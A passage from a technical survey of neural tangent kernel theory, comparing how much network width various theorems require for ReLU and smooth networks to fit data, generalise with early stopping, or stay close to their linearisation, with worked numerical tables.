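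To bound R′, Ji and Telgarsky use an argument like the classical convergence proof for the perceptron. Each step moves a weight vector by at most η/√m times the average slope of the loss, and moves the weights as a whole along U by at least 3γη/4 times that slope. Because the weights stay within √2 D of W*, they can move at most (1 + √2)D along U. This bounds the sum of the average slopes over all steps, so R′ is at most 4D/(γ√m). An earlier proof by Atsushi Nitanda and Taiji Suzuki, for smooth activations, bounded the same sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which adds a factor of √T, and the width they require grows as 1/ε².

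With this R′, the change due to flips is 16D²/(γ²√m). Keeping it below Dγ/4 requires m ≥ 4,096 D²/γ⁶. Since D is proportional to 1/γ, the required width scales as 1/γ⁸.

This theorem is about fitting, and it guarantees little about how close the network stays to its linearisation. The same count of flipped units gives a bound of about √m R′² on the difference between the output and its first-order expansion at the same weights. At the smallest width allowed, this bound equals S, which is 11.3 for n = 1,000 and δ = ε = 0.01. An output of 4.6 on the correct side already gives a loss of 0.01, so the guarantee allows a Taylor error more than twice as large as the output. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 13,000 times as many units.

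### Why training has to stop

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so under gradient descent the weights never stop moving. The gradient of the output has length at most one, so the output on any example changes by no more than the total distance the weights travel. A training loss of ε requires some yᵢf(xᵢ) to be at least about ln(1/ε), so the weights must travel at least about that far, up to a correction for the starting output. This distance grows without limit as ε shrinks, whereas under squared loss the whole path has finite length.

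At a fixed width, the theorem therefore holds only up to a stopping time. Solving its condition for ε shows that it covers losses down to about

ε = 4 exp( √(2 ln(12n/δ)) − γ⁴√m/256 ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, lowering the target loss from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ requires about three times the width. With γ = 0.1, n = 1,000, δ = ε = 0.01 and a step size of 1, the stopping time T is about 41 million steps. Ji and Telgarsky leave open whether gradient descent learns something beyond the kernel once the weights have moved far enough.

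### What paired initialisation changes

Munteanu and colleagues reduce γ⁻⁸ to γ⁻². Their theorem requires

m ≥ 16 ln(6n/δ)/γ²

for the same kind of guarantee. With paired initialisation the starting output is zero, which removes the term √(2 ln(12n/δ)) from S. That saves a logarithm and leaves the exponent at eight.

The rest of the gain comes from the size of the starting weights. In their appendix, Munteanu and colleagues multiply all the starting weights by a large factor β, which is absent from their main text. The starting output is still zero because the units come in pairs. The features and γ do not change either, because a ReLU unit's gradient depends on whether the unit is active and not on the length of its weight vector. But the starting weighted sums are now so far from zero that no unit flips on any training input before the stopping time. This removes the change due to flips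 and the condition that produced γ⁻⁸. Only a concentration condition remains, and by Hoeffding's inequality a width of order γ⁻² log n is enough for U to separate the data at the start with margin γ/2.

Multiplying the starting weights by β is equivalent to using an output scale α = β and adjusting the step size. For γ = 0.1, n = 1,000 and δ = ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 21,300 units and a β of about 10¹⁴. Near 10¹⁴, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 0.016 apart, while a training step moves a weight by less than 0.007, so rounding would erase most of the training.

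A smaller output scale should also work. Rerunning Ji and Telgarsky's argument with paired initialisation and a general output scale α gives the requirement that α√m be at least of order log(1/ε)/γ⁴. Up to logarithms, the required width is then of order γ⁻⁸ at α = 1, γ⁻⁴ at α = √m, and γ⁻² once α is of order γ⁻³. In the example, an α of around 10⁷ would be enough. As with squared loss, the exponent improves as the network becomes lazier.

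### Lower bounds and their conditions

A network needs at least about n/4 units to classify the alternating points on a circle correctly, whatever the loss or training method. Since γ is about 1/n for these points, the minimum width is of order 1/γ. Munteanu and colleagues also show that a network with fewer than n/12 − 2 units misclassifies more than a sixth of the points.

A slightly larger lower bound, of order (1/γ) log n, applies to any proof that begins by showing that the features at initialisation can separate the data. Take four neighbouring points on the circle with alternating labels. If every unit is active on all four or on none of them, the linearised network is linear on those points and cannot classify them all correctly. Each group of four therefore needs some unit that is active on only part of it, and a random unit does this for a given group with probability 6/n. Covering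 every group is the coupon collector's problem, and takes on the order of n log n units. Below that width, gradient descent might still succeed, but a proof would have to go beyond the kernel at initialisation. Ji and Telgarsky earlier proved a bound of this kind on the noisy 2-XOR data, with the smaller order γ^(−1/2).

The γ⁻² log n in the upper bound is unavoidable if the proof uses the particular separator U described above, in which unit j uses the vector v(wⱼ). The margin of U on an example is an average of independent terms with mean γ. On the circle data each term has a variance of at least 1/8, so the average fluctuates by order 1/√m. The fluctuation must be smaller than γ on all n examples at once, which requires a width of order γ⁻² log n.

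In two dimensions, Munteanu and colleagues avoid this with a better separator. They divide the plane into on the order of 1/γ wedges and rescale the movement of the units in each wedge to correct for the random number of initial weights in it. This removes the noise from the counts, so a width of order (1/γ) log n is enough, which matches the lower bound for proofs that use the kernel at initialisation. In d dimensions the number of cells grows as (1/γ)^(d−1), so the advantage is gone by d = 3.

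| Width | What it holds for |
|---|---|
| at least order 1/γ | some data sets, any loss and training method |
| at least order (1/γ) log n | some data sets, proofs that need separable features at initialisation |
| at least order γ⁻² log n | some data sets, proofs that use the separator U |
| order (1/γ) log n is enough | inputs in two dimensions, paired units, very large output scale |
| order γ⁻² log n is enough | any inputs, paired units, very large output scale |
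| order γ⁻⁸ log n is enough | any inputs, output scale 1 |

Munteanu and colleagues conjecture that the required width is of order γ⁻² in general. Their candidate hard case is a set of γ⁻² random points with random labels, in a dimension of order log(1/γ). If such data have a margin of order γ, a network that classifies them all must store γ⁻² random bits in its weights. Since the weights can be rounded without losing the margin, this takes at least order γ⁻² units, up to logarithms. The argument still lacks a proof that the margin of such data is that large.

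### Random labels bring n back

The margin bounds look almost independent of the sample size, but γ itself can depend on n. For any v, the average over the examples of the left-hand side in the definition of γ is at most √(yᵀH∞y)/n. If the labels are random signs, the expected value of yᵀH∞y is the sum of the diagonal entries of H∞, which is n/2. So for random labels γ is typically at most about 1/√(2n), no matter how good the inputs are. Ji and Telgarsky prove a version that holds with probability 0.9. (They give it as 1/√(20n), but Markov's inequality yields √(5/n), which has the same order.)

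An example from Munteanu and colleagues attains this value. Take the n = 2d inputs with a single non-zero coordinate, equal to +1 or −1. The kernel matrix is half the identity, so λ₀ = 1/2, the largest value possible. For every choice of labels, γ is exactly 1/√(2n). Ji and Telgarsky's γ⁻⁸ is then 16n⁴, equal to Song and Yang's n⁴/λ₀⁴ for the same data, while Munteanu and colleagues' γ⁻² is 2n.

For general inputs, γ cannot be much smaller than this unless the data are badly conditioned. The kernel function that fits the labels exactly corresponds to a v of length at most ‖X‖√n/λ₀, where X is the matrix of inputs. Dividing v by this bound gives γ ≥ λ₀/(‖X‖√n), so γ⁻² is at most n‖X‖²/λ₀², the expression that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's method gives for smooth activations under squared loss. Since ‖X‖² is at most n, this is at most n²/λ₀², the width that Munteanu and colleagues need for squared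 loss. For Du and colleagues' inputs with random signs as labels, γ lies between about 0.004 and 0.022.

The table gives the widths with constants and logarithms included, for δ = ε = 0.01.

| Data | γ | Ji and Telgarsky, n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Munteanu and colleagues, n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable, γ₀ = 1/2 | 1/4 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 3,400 | 5,200 |
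| Noisy 2-XOR, d = 20 | 0.012 | 2.1 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁶ |
| Single-coordinate inputs, any labels | 1/√(2n) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10³² | 4.3 × 10⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁸ |

At a thousand examples, the XOR data look harder than random labels. But the XOR margin does not shrink as more examples arrive, and at a million examples random labels need far more units. The bound of Ji and Telgarsky barely depends on n, but it grows with the eighth power of the inverse margin, which makes it impractical for anything but the easiest data.

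### Deep ReLU networks

The identity f = ⟨∇f, W⟩ fails for deeper networks, because scaling the weights of L layers by c multiplies the output by c^L. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with an approximate version. A constant linearisation error is enough for classification, so the width can still be polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε. The paper's theorem also lets the kernel classifier misclassify a small fraction of the examples, so a few mislabelled near-duplicates need not increase the required width.

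Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) sharpened this argument in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*. They show that the linearisation error is of order L^(8/3) R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms, if the weights stay within a distance R of their start. Keeping this error below a constant takes a width of order L¹⁶R⁸. Since R is of order 1/γ, the width is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, compared with L²²/γ⁸ for Chen and colleagues. They define γ by the features of the finite network at its random start, so their assumption already includes the concentration condition. For smooth activations, they cite a 2025 result by Hossein Taheri and others in which the exponent of 1/γ is 6L + 4, which grows with depth.

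The width needed for a small test error is less settled. Li and colleagues prove a test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), up to logarithms. Their conference version requires a width that depends on n only through logarithms, but the preprint requires a width n³ times larger and lists the polylogarithmic case as an open problem.

For two-layer networks, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yunwen Lei and others that improves the test error but keeps the width at γ⁻⁸. So at the ordinary output scale, the exponent of 1/γ for ReLU networks in this line of work is still 8, as it was in 2019. Practical networks seem to need far fewer units. Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 128 units on the noisy 2-XOR data and found a test error of about 0.15d²/n, the scaling their theory predicts. For d = 6 and 64 examples, with δ = ε = 0.01, the theorem of Munteanu and colleagues requires about 80,000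 units, and that of Ji and Telgarsky requires about 4 × 10¹⁷.

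## Regression with early stopping: width set by how smooth the target is

Unlike the margin bounds for classification, the width bounds for exactly fitting numerical labels contain a power of 1/λ₀, so they get worse as more inputs are drawn from the same distribution and λ₀ shrinks. The alternative is to stop training before the network has fitted the directions with small eigenvalues. The required width then depends on the stopping time and on the target function relating inputs to labels. For some targets, this width is smaller than n.

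### How fast λ₀ shrinks

The simplest case is inputs on a line. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers a ReLU network whose units have constant terms, with both layers trained, and proves that λ₀ lies between two constant multiples of the smallest gap between any two inputs. With n equally spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1, λ₀ falls as 1/n. With n independent uniform points, the smallest gap averages 1/(n² − 1), so λ₀ falls as 1/n². Song and Yang's width of n⁴/λ₀⁴ therefore grows as n⁸ for equally spaced points and as n¹² for random ones.

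λ₀ declines more slowly with n in higher dimensions. If the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the smallest angle between any two of n points is of order n^(−2/(d−1)), and λ₀ is at most of that order. So n⁴/λ₀⁴ grows at least as fast as n^(4+8/(d−1)), which is n⁸ for d = 3 and about n^4.9 for d = 10.

*On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Su and Yang, 2019) proves that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n tends to zero as n grows. That eigenvalue is λ₀/n in the notation used here, so it would tend to zero even if λ₀ stayed constant. Since λ₀ is at most 1/2, λ₀/n is at most 1/(2n). If the loss is an average over the examples, as in all the papers in this section, and the step size is at most 1, it takes at least 2n steps before the theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees that the error has fallen by a factor of e.

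Fitting every label is also a poor goal when the labels contain noise. Lai and colleagues show that if a wide enough network trains on n equally spaced points for a time of order n² log n, its output almost exactly follows the straight lines that join neighbouring data points. Its prediction error, the mean squared difference from the target on new inputs, then stays above a positive constant however large n is. If training stops at a time of order n^(2/3) instead, the prediction error falls as n^(−2/3), the fastest rate any method can guarantee for every target in the class they consider.

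### Learning only the leading eigenfunctions

As n grows, the largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n converge to fixed numbers μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, which tend to zero as j grows. Each μⱼ has an eigenfunction, a function of the input. The linearised model's error along each eigenfunction decays at a rate set by μⱼ, as in Arora and colleagues' training curve. After T steps of size η, the model has therefore learned most of the target's component along each eigenfunction with μⱼ well above 1/(ηT), and little of its component along each one with μⱼ well below.

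Su and Yang use this to remove λ₀ from the width. They train the hidden weights of the usual ReLU network from a paired initialisation, with noise-free labels between −1 and 1. Suppose the target is a combination of the leading eigenfunctions. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue among them, and let g be the gap between μ and the next distinct eigenvalue. For large n, a width of order n log n/μ⁴ is then enough to keep the root-mean-square training error after t steps below

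(1 − ¾μ)ᵗ + 16√(2 log(2/δ)) / (g√n).

After a number of steps of order (log n)/μ, the error is of order 1/√n, and training stops there.

The proof is similar to Song and Yang's but uses Q, the sum over all steps of η times the root-mean-square residual. No weight vector moves further than Q/√m, so the fraction of units that flip on a given input is of order Q/√m. At each step the flips change the outputs by at most about that fraction of the residual, and these changes add up to order Q²/√m over the whole run. Keeping the total below a tolerance c requires a width of order Q⁴/c².

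Q is of order n/λ₀ for exact fitting, but of order 1/μ, independent of n, for Su and Yang's targets. Their width includes a factor of n only because they set c to 1/√n. With a fixed tolerance, such as a root-mean-square error of 0.1, their width condition depends on n only through a logarithm.

The factors that do not depend on n can still be very large. For a linear target and inputs spread uniformly over the sphere in 10 dimensions, the eigenvalue of the linear functions is 1/(4d) = 0.025, so 1/μ⁴ is about 2.6 million. The next eigenvalue, which belongs to the constant functions, is about 0.017, so the gap g is about 0.008. With δ = 0.01, the theorem then applies only to data sets of more than about 20 million examples. Su and Yang's experiment used 2,000 units and 1,000 examples. Training was slower in higher dimensions, and slower for quadratic targets than for linear ones.

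### Smoothness and eigenvalue decay

Few realistic targets are combinations of a handful of eigenfunctions. The theory of kernel regression instead describes how quickly a target's coefficients shrink along the sequence of eigenfunctions. Write the target as a sum of cⱼφⱼ, where φⱼ is the j-th eigenfunction scaled to have mean square one. The source condition with smoothness ν and norm G requires that

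Σⱼ cⱼ² / μⱼ^(2ν) ≤ G².

Since μⱼ tends to zero, the sum is finite only if the coefficients shrink fast enough, and a larger ν requires them to shrink faster. At ν = 1/2, the left side is the squared norm of the target in the kernel's function space, so the target belongs to that space whenever ν is at least 1/2, as *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* notes. G is the target norm for this setting.

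The value of ν depends on how many derivatives the target has and on the input dimension. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), the function space of the ReLU kernel on a d-dimensional cube consists of the functions with (d+1)/2 square-integrable derivatives. A target with k such derivatives then has ν = k/(d+1). Reaching ν = 1/2 takes one derivative in one dimension and 50 in 99 dimensions.

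Eigenvalue decay depends on both the kernel and the inputs. If the eigenvalues μⱼ fall as j^(−1/b), with b between 0 and 1, then about λ^(−b) of them exceed a small threshold λ. When b is smaller, fewer eigenvalues are large enough for training to pick up noise along their eigenfunctions. For two-layer ReLU networks and uniform inputs on the sphere, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a decay of j^(−d/(d−1)), so b = 1 − 1/d. For inputs on an interval, Lai and colleagues prove a decay of j⁻², so b = 1/2.

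### Width as a function of stopping time

The most detailed width bound in these terms comes from Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?* They use a smooth activation, paired initialisation and noisy labels of bounded size, and train all the weights by gradient descent with a constant step size. Provided that 2ν + b > 1, training stops after

T = n^(1/(2ν+b))

steps, and the prediction error is of order T^(−2ν), the best possible rate. Up to logarithms and a power of d, the width must be at least of order

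T^(2ν) if ν ≥ 1/2, and T^(3−4ν) if ν < 1/2.

For ν ≥ 1/2 this is n^(2ν/(2ν+b)), which is at most n, so a network can learn such a target at the best possible rate with fewer units than examples. The lower bound of order n from the points on a circle does not apply, because training stops before the network fits every label. An earlier theorem by Nitanda and Suzuki for stochastic gradient descent in the same setting needed a width exponential in n.

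Both formulas come from one calculation. Nguyen and Mücke split the root-mean-square error on new inputs into three parts: the Taylor error at the weights the network has reached, the gap between the Taylor expansion and a separately trained linearised model, and the linearised model's own error. The last part is of order T^(−ν). If the weights travel a total distance D, the Taylor error is at most of order D³/√m. Two powers of D come from the second-order term. The third comes from the trained output weights, because the proof allows a single output weight to move the whole distance D. To keep the bound on the Taylor error no larger than order T^(−ν), the width must be at least of order D⁶T^(2ν).

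For ν ≥ 1/2, Nguyen and Mücke bound the distance D by 160 log T, so D⁶ adds only logarithmic factors. For ν < 1/2, D grows as T^(1/2−ν), up to logarithmic factors, so D⁶T^(2ν) becomes T^(3−4ν).

For ν ≥ 1/2, the required width is roughly one divided by the prediction error. In this range, smoother targets need fewer steps but more units, because the network has to match a more accurate linearised model. With n = 10,000, b = 1/2 and all constants set to one, raising ν from 1/2 to 1 cuts the number of steps T from 464 to 40 and raises the width from 464 to about 1,600. Rough targets need far more steps and units, with T about 4,300 and the width about 3.5 million at ν = 0.3.

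The linearised model also needs a minimum number of units to reach the same prediction error, and this requirement corresponds to the concentration condition. Nguyen and Mücke put this number at order T for ν < 1/2 and T^(1+b(2ν−1)) for ν between 1/2 and 1. At ν = 1/2 both conditions require order T units, whereas they require different widths in the worst-case bounds at the usual output scale.

The target norm G does not appear in the width formula. The proof bounds part of the weights' movement by a term proportional to G T^(1/2−ν), then leaves this factor out of the next line. For ν ≥ 1/2 the factor is at most G, so the omission only hides that D can grow in proportion to G. For ν < 1/2 the factor also grows with T, and restoring it changes the width to T^(6−10ν). The linearised model moves only a distance of order G T^(1/2−ν), so the published exponent is probably right, but the proof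 as written does not establish it.

The constant 160 is also proved only for very large data sets. The proof requires n to exceed (784κ² log³(60/δ))^((2ν+b)/(2ν−1)), where κ² bounds the kernel's values and is at least 4. For ν = 1, b = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, that is at least about 6 × 10¹⁵ examples. At ν = 1/2 the exponent is infinite, so no data set is large enough. The distance is still of order log T in that case, but with a constant of at least 60,000 at δ = 0.01.

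In practice ν and b are unknown, so the formula for T cannot be used directly. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the stopping time from the data in the same setting. The rule for networks differs from the one for kernel methods only by a factor logarithmic in the width.

### ReLU networks and noisy labels

For ReLU networks the known widths are far larger. Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, train the hidden weights from a paired initialisation. The target must lie in the kernel's function space, but the inputs can have any distribution with a density on a bounded set. Their stopping time is of order 1/ε², where ε solves

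σ √( (1/n) Σⱼ min(μⱼ, ε²) ) = ε²

and σ is the noise level. The prediction error is then of order ε², and the width must be at least of order d^(5/2)/ε²⁵.

Yang and Li's bound requires a width of d^(5/2) T^12.5, where T is the stopping time. If the eigenvalues fall as j^(−1/b), T is n^(1/(1+b)). Nguyen and Mücke's stopping time is the same for ν = 1/2, but their width grows only as T. Yang and Li's bound still improves on earlier theorems for ReLU networks in this setting, which required a width of order n²⁴ or a power of 1/λ₀.

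Noise explains part of the difference from Su and Yang's result. Before the stopping time, the residuals do not fall much below the noise level, so their running total Q grows in proportion to T. A single weight vector can therefore move a distance of order T/√m. The counting argument in Su and Yang's proof then gives a difference of up to order T²/√m between the training outputs of the network and those of the linearised model. Keeping this difference below T^(−1/2), the linearised model's error at ν = 1/2, would require a width of order T⁵.

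Yang and Li also need the network to stay close to the kernel on every possible input. They show that, on any input, the fraction of units at risk of flipping is at most of order √d T^(1/2)/m^(1/5). Because of the fifth root, m must grow by a factor of 32 to halve this bound. The width d^(5/2)T^12.5 brings the bound down to T⁻².

Lai and colleagues require only that the width be "sufficiently large". Their theorem on early stopping rests on a comparison between the network and the kernel that holds at all times, including long after training would have stopped, so λ₀ comes back into the condition. The inequalities in their supplement require a width slightly above order (n/λ₀)⁴, essentially Song and Yang's bound. (Their bound on the movement of the weights is too small by a factor of n, but correcting it does not change this power.)

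*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) bounds training speed using all the eigenvalues together instead of only the smallest. But its width condition for a network of depth L still contains the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue raised to the power 6L + 4.

### An example with 10,000 examples

The values ν = 1/2 and b = 1/2 correspond to one-dimensional inputs, a ReLU kernel and a target with one square-integrable derivative. For these values, with n = 10,000 and constants set to one, training stops after T = 10,000^(2/3) ≈ 464 steps, and the prediction error is about 1/464, or 0.002. The table omits logarithmic factors.

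| Source of the width | Activation | Width | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Mücke | smooth | T | 464 |
| Su and Yang's count, with noisy labels | ReLU | T⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Yang and Li | ReLU | T^12.5 | 2.2 × 10³³ |
| Lai and colleagues, equally spaced inputs | ReLU | n⁸ | 10³² |
| Lai and colleagues, random inputs | ReLU | n¹² | 10⁴⁸ |

The width in the first row is the least realistic if taken literally. Including the factor log⁶T raises it to about 25 million units. With the proof's constants for D at ν = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, D⁶T is about 10³⁶, which is more than Yang and Li's entry with its constant set to one. The small figure therefore shows how the required width grows with n, but it cannot be used to choose a network for 10,000 examples.

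If the target norm G doubles, T stays at 464 because Nguyen and Mücke's stopping time does not depend on G. The weights move up to twice as far, and D⁶ grows by a factor of 64. Keeping the Taylor error at the same absolute size takes about 30,000 units instead of 464. If the Taylor error may double along with the target, about 7,400 units are enough. With fixed output weights, the Taylor error would grow as D² instead of D³, so the required width would grow by a factor of 16 instead of 64 in the first case and 4 instead of 16 in the second.

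A larger target also justifies longer training, because the signal is stronger relative to the noise. The prediction error from unlearned signal is of order G²T^(−2ν), and the error from noise is of order T^b/n. Balancing them makes the best T proportional to (G²n)^(1/(2ν+b)), so doubling G changes the best T as much as quadrupling the number of examples. In this example, doubling G lengthens training from 464 steps to about 1,170. Every width in the table that depends on T also grows, and Yang and Li's grows by a factor of about 100,000.

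## How fast a network drifts from its linearisation, with a matching lower bound

Most of the width bounds so far guarantee that training fits the labels or reaches some prediction error, and closeness to the linearisation is only a step in the proof. Chizat and colleagues gave the first theorem that bounds the closeness itself. *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid* (Boix-Adserà and Littwin, 2023) improved it and showed that the improved bound is the best possible for smooth models in general. Both theorems bound the distance between the outputs of a model and those of its separately trained linearisation after training for a time T. Neither involves λ₀, so both apply even if training stops long before the labels are fitted.

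### A gap that grows as the square of the training time

Let h(w) be the vector of the model's n training outputs at weights w, and let y be the vector of labels, both divided by √n so that their lengths are root-mean-square values over the training set. The model predicts αh(w), the loss is R = ½‖αh(w) − y‖², and training is gradient flow on R/α².

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Training time (for small steps, the number of steps times the step size) |
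| R₀ | Loss at the start, which is ½ for labels of ±1 and a starting output of zero |
| Dh | Jacobian: the matrix of derivatives of h in the weights |
| Lip(h) | The most that h can change per unit of distance the weights move |
| Lip(Dh) | The most that Dh can change, in spectral norm, per unit of distance |

Chizat and colleagues prove that for the squared loss the gap at time T is at most

2 T² Lip(h)² Lip(Dh) R₀ / α.

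(Boix-Adserà and Littwin restate this without the 2, because they take the length of the starting residual to be √R₀ when it is √(2R₀).)

In the proof, the weights move at a speed of at most Lip(h)√(2R₀)/α, so by time t they have travelled at most t Lip(h)√(2R₀)/α. The kernel is the Jacobian times its transpose, so it changes by at most 2 Lip(h) Lip(Dh) times the distance travelled. Subtracting the two residual equations then shows that the gap grows no faster than the change in the kernel times the length of the residual, which is at most √(2R₀). One factor of T comes from the distance travelled and the other from integrating the gap's growth rate over time.

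Chizat and colleagues have two companion theorems. One covers general smooth losses when the starting output is zero. The gap is again of order 1/α, but the constants grow exponentially with T, so the theorem is of little use for long training. The other covers strongly convex losses and holds at all times, provided the Jacobian's smallest singular value σ at the start is positive. For the squared loss with a starting output of zero it needs

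α > 32 ‖y‖ ‖Dh‖ Lip(Dh) / σ³.

Boix-Adserà and Littwin use a finite T because real problems tend to be badly conditioned, which makes σ tiny and this condition very hard to meet.

### Replacing T² by T

Boix-Adserà and Littwin prove that the gap at time T is at most

min( 6κ√R₀, √(8R₀) ), where κ = (T/α) Lip(Dh) √R₀.

This κ is, up to a factor of √2, the laziness criterion κ of the first section multiplied by T‖Dh‖². The second term in the minimum is trivial, because neither residual can be longer than √(2R₀) and so the two are at most 2√(2R₀) apart. The theorem holds up to time T = α²ρ²/R₀, where ρ is the radius around the starting weights within which Lip(Dh) is valid.

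The improvement begins with a better bound on how far the weights travel. Under gradient flow, the quantity R/α² falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. It cannot fall by more than R₀/α² in total, so the squared speed adds up to at most R₀/α² over the whole run. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖w(T) − w(0)‖ ≤ √(T R₀) / α.

The distance therefore grows as √T instead of T, and it no longer depends on Lip(h). Putting this into the older proof already lowers T² to T^(3/2).

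Getting the bound down to T requires a different comparison. Boix-Adserà and Littwin explain it with a simplified version in which the network's kernel has its final value from the start. If J is the initial Jacobian and J + E the final one, the residuals of the network and its linearisation at time T are exp(−(J+E)(J+E)ᵀT) r(0) and exp(−JJᵀT) r(0). The lemma bounds the difference between the two matrix exponentials by 2‖E‖√T in spectral norm.

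The reason for the √T is easiest to see with a single weight and a single output, where J is a slope s and the exponential is exp(−s²T). Its derivative in s, −2sT exp(−s²T), is largest in magnitude at s = 1/√(2T), where its size is about 0.86√T. At much steeper slopes, a small change in s alters the kernel s² a lot, but the residual has almost vanished by time T. At much shallower slopes, the residual is still there, but the kernel hardly changes. The older proof multiplies the largest possible change in the kernel by the full starting residual, although the two never occur together. For matrices, the newer proof applies the same estimate to the derivative along the path from J to J + E.

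The Jacobian changes by at most Lip(Dh) times the distance travelled, so ‖E‖ ≤ Lip(Dh)√(T R₀)/α. Multiplying this bound by 2√T gives 2κ, and multiplying again by ‖r(0)‖ = √(2R₀) gives 2√2 κ√R₀, so the gap is at most 3κ√R₀.

In the full proof the kernel varies with time, so a single exponential no longer describes the network's evolution. Boix-Adserà and Littwin split training into many short intervals, write the evolution as a product of one exponential per interval, and bound the difference between two such products. This adds a term in κ², and the bound on the gap becomes (2κ + 3κ²)√(2R₀). Wherever this is smaller than the trivial bound, it is also smaller than 6κ√R₀.

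The new bound is smaller than the old one once T Lip(h)² exceeds 3. Since Lip(h)² is roughly the largest eigenvalue of the kernel, this happens soon after the network has learned the fastest direction. The improvement over the old bound grows with the time needed to learn the slower directions.

### Width as a function of training time and error

Boix-Adserà and Littwin apply the theorem to a two-layer network with an overall multiplier of 1/m. Lip(Dh) does not depend on the width of this network, so at a fixed α neither does the bound. This reflects how the network trains rather than a weakness of the proof, since Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, show for Gaussian inputs that at this scale the hidden weights move by at least order √(d/n) times their length, even in the limit of infinite width.

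Setting α = √m turns the multiplier into the usual 1/√m. (Earlier sections count α from the 1/√m network, so they would call this α = 1.) The gap is then at most of order T/√m, for times up to order m. To keep the gap below ε, the width must be of order

m = (T/ε)².

The theorem of Chizat and colleagues gives T⁴/ε² instead.

The constants are easy to compute if only the hidden weights are trained. For inputs of length one, Lip(Dh) is at most the largest second derivative of the activation divided by √m, which is 0.77/√m for tanh, and Lip(h) is at most 1. With labels of ±1 and paired initialisation, R₀ is ½. The new bound on the gap is 2.31 T/√m, and the old one is 0.77 T²/√m. The table gives the widths that keep the gap below 0.1.

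| Training time T | Chizat and colleagues | Boix-Adserà and Littwin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 × 10⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁴ |
| 100 | 5.9 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 5.9 × 10¹³ | 5.3 × 10⁸ |

The sample size does not appear in this table, and neither does a failure probability, because the theorem holds for every draw of the starting weights. Both matter only because they affect how long training must last.

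### Training until the data fit

Neither paper converts its bound into a width for fitting n examples, but the conversion is short. With the loss averaged over the examples, the kernel matrix is divided by n, so the slowest component of the linearised model's residual decays as exp(−λ₀T/n). Shrinking it to a fraction ε takes a time

T = (n/λ₀) ln(1/ε).

Up to logarithms, and for a fixed error, the older bound then needs a width of order (n/λ₀)⁴ and the newer one (n/λ₀)². The theorem of Chizat and colleagues that holds at all times needs a width between the two, of order (n/λ₀)³, because its σ² is λ₀/n here.

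The calculation assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is close to λ₀. The earlier matrix Chernoff bound guarantees an eigenvalue of at least λ₀/2 at a smaller width. Halving the eigenvalue doubles T, which quadruples the newer width bound.

These widths have the same form as two worst-case bounds for ReLU networks, n⁴/λ₀⁴ at the usual output scale (Song and Yang) and n²/λ₀² at a scale √m times larger (Munteanu and colleagues). The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because those theorems are about fitting and their proofs must handle units that switch on and off. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's method for smooth activations at the usual scale is a closer comparison. It gives n‖X‖²/λ₀², where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the input matrix. The newer bound gives the same expression with the sharper estimate Lip(Dh) ≤ 0.77‖X‖/√(nm). So for smooth activations, staying within ε of the linearisation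 on the training inputs requires only a factor of order ln²(1/ε)/ε² more width than fitting does.

For example, for tanh and Du and colleagues' inputs with n = d = 1,000, Montanari and Zhong's formula for the smallest eigenvalue gives λ₀ ≈ 0.1. Reducing the slowest component to 1 per cent of its initial value then takes T ≈ 46,000. For a gap below 0.1, the widths are as follows.

| Estimate used for the inputs | Chizat and colleagues | Boix-Adserà and Littwin |
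|---|---|---|
| Length one only | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Also ‖X‖² ≈ 4 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁹ |

A network of 4.5 billion units would take up about 18 terabytes, almost the same size as the one Munteanu and colleagues require for 1,000 examples. But this theorem uses the ordinary output scale, and it guarantees that the network stays close to its linearisation as well as fitting the training data.

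Several assumptions limit the comparison:

- The activation must be smooth. If both layers are trained, it must also be bounded, along with its first three derivatives.
- The gap is a root-mean-square over the training set. A single output could be off by up to √n times as much, and the theorem does not cover new inputs.
- The width grows as 1/ε², whereas the fitting theorems reach zero training error at a fixed width.

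The training time estimate n/λ₀ is pessimistic. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* shows that the convergence rate based on the smallest eigenvalue does not match measured training curves. If the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, a much shorter T is enough, which reduces the required width in proportion to T².

However, the theorem's bound does not improve when the target is easy to learn. In the earlier example of early stopping with 10,000 examples, training stops after T ≈ 464, when the root-mean-square error is about T^(−1/2). To keep the gap that small, the theorem requires a width of order T³, while Nguyen and Mücke require only order T. With constants set to one, these widths are 10⁸ and 464. One of the two extra factors of T arises because Boix-Adserà and Littwin must allow the weights to travel a distance of order √T,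 whereas Nguyen and Mücke bound that distance by order log T for such targets.

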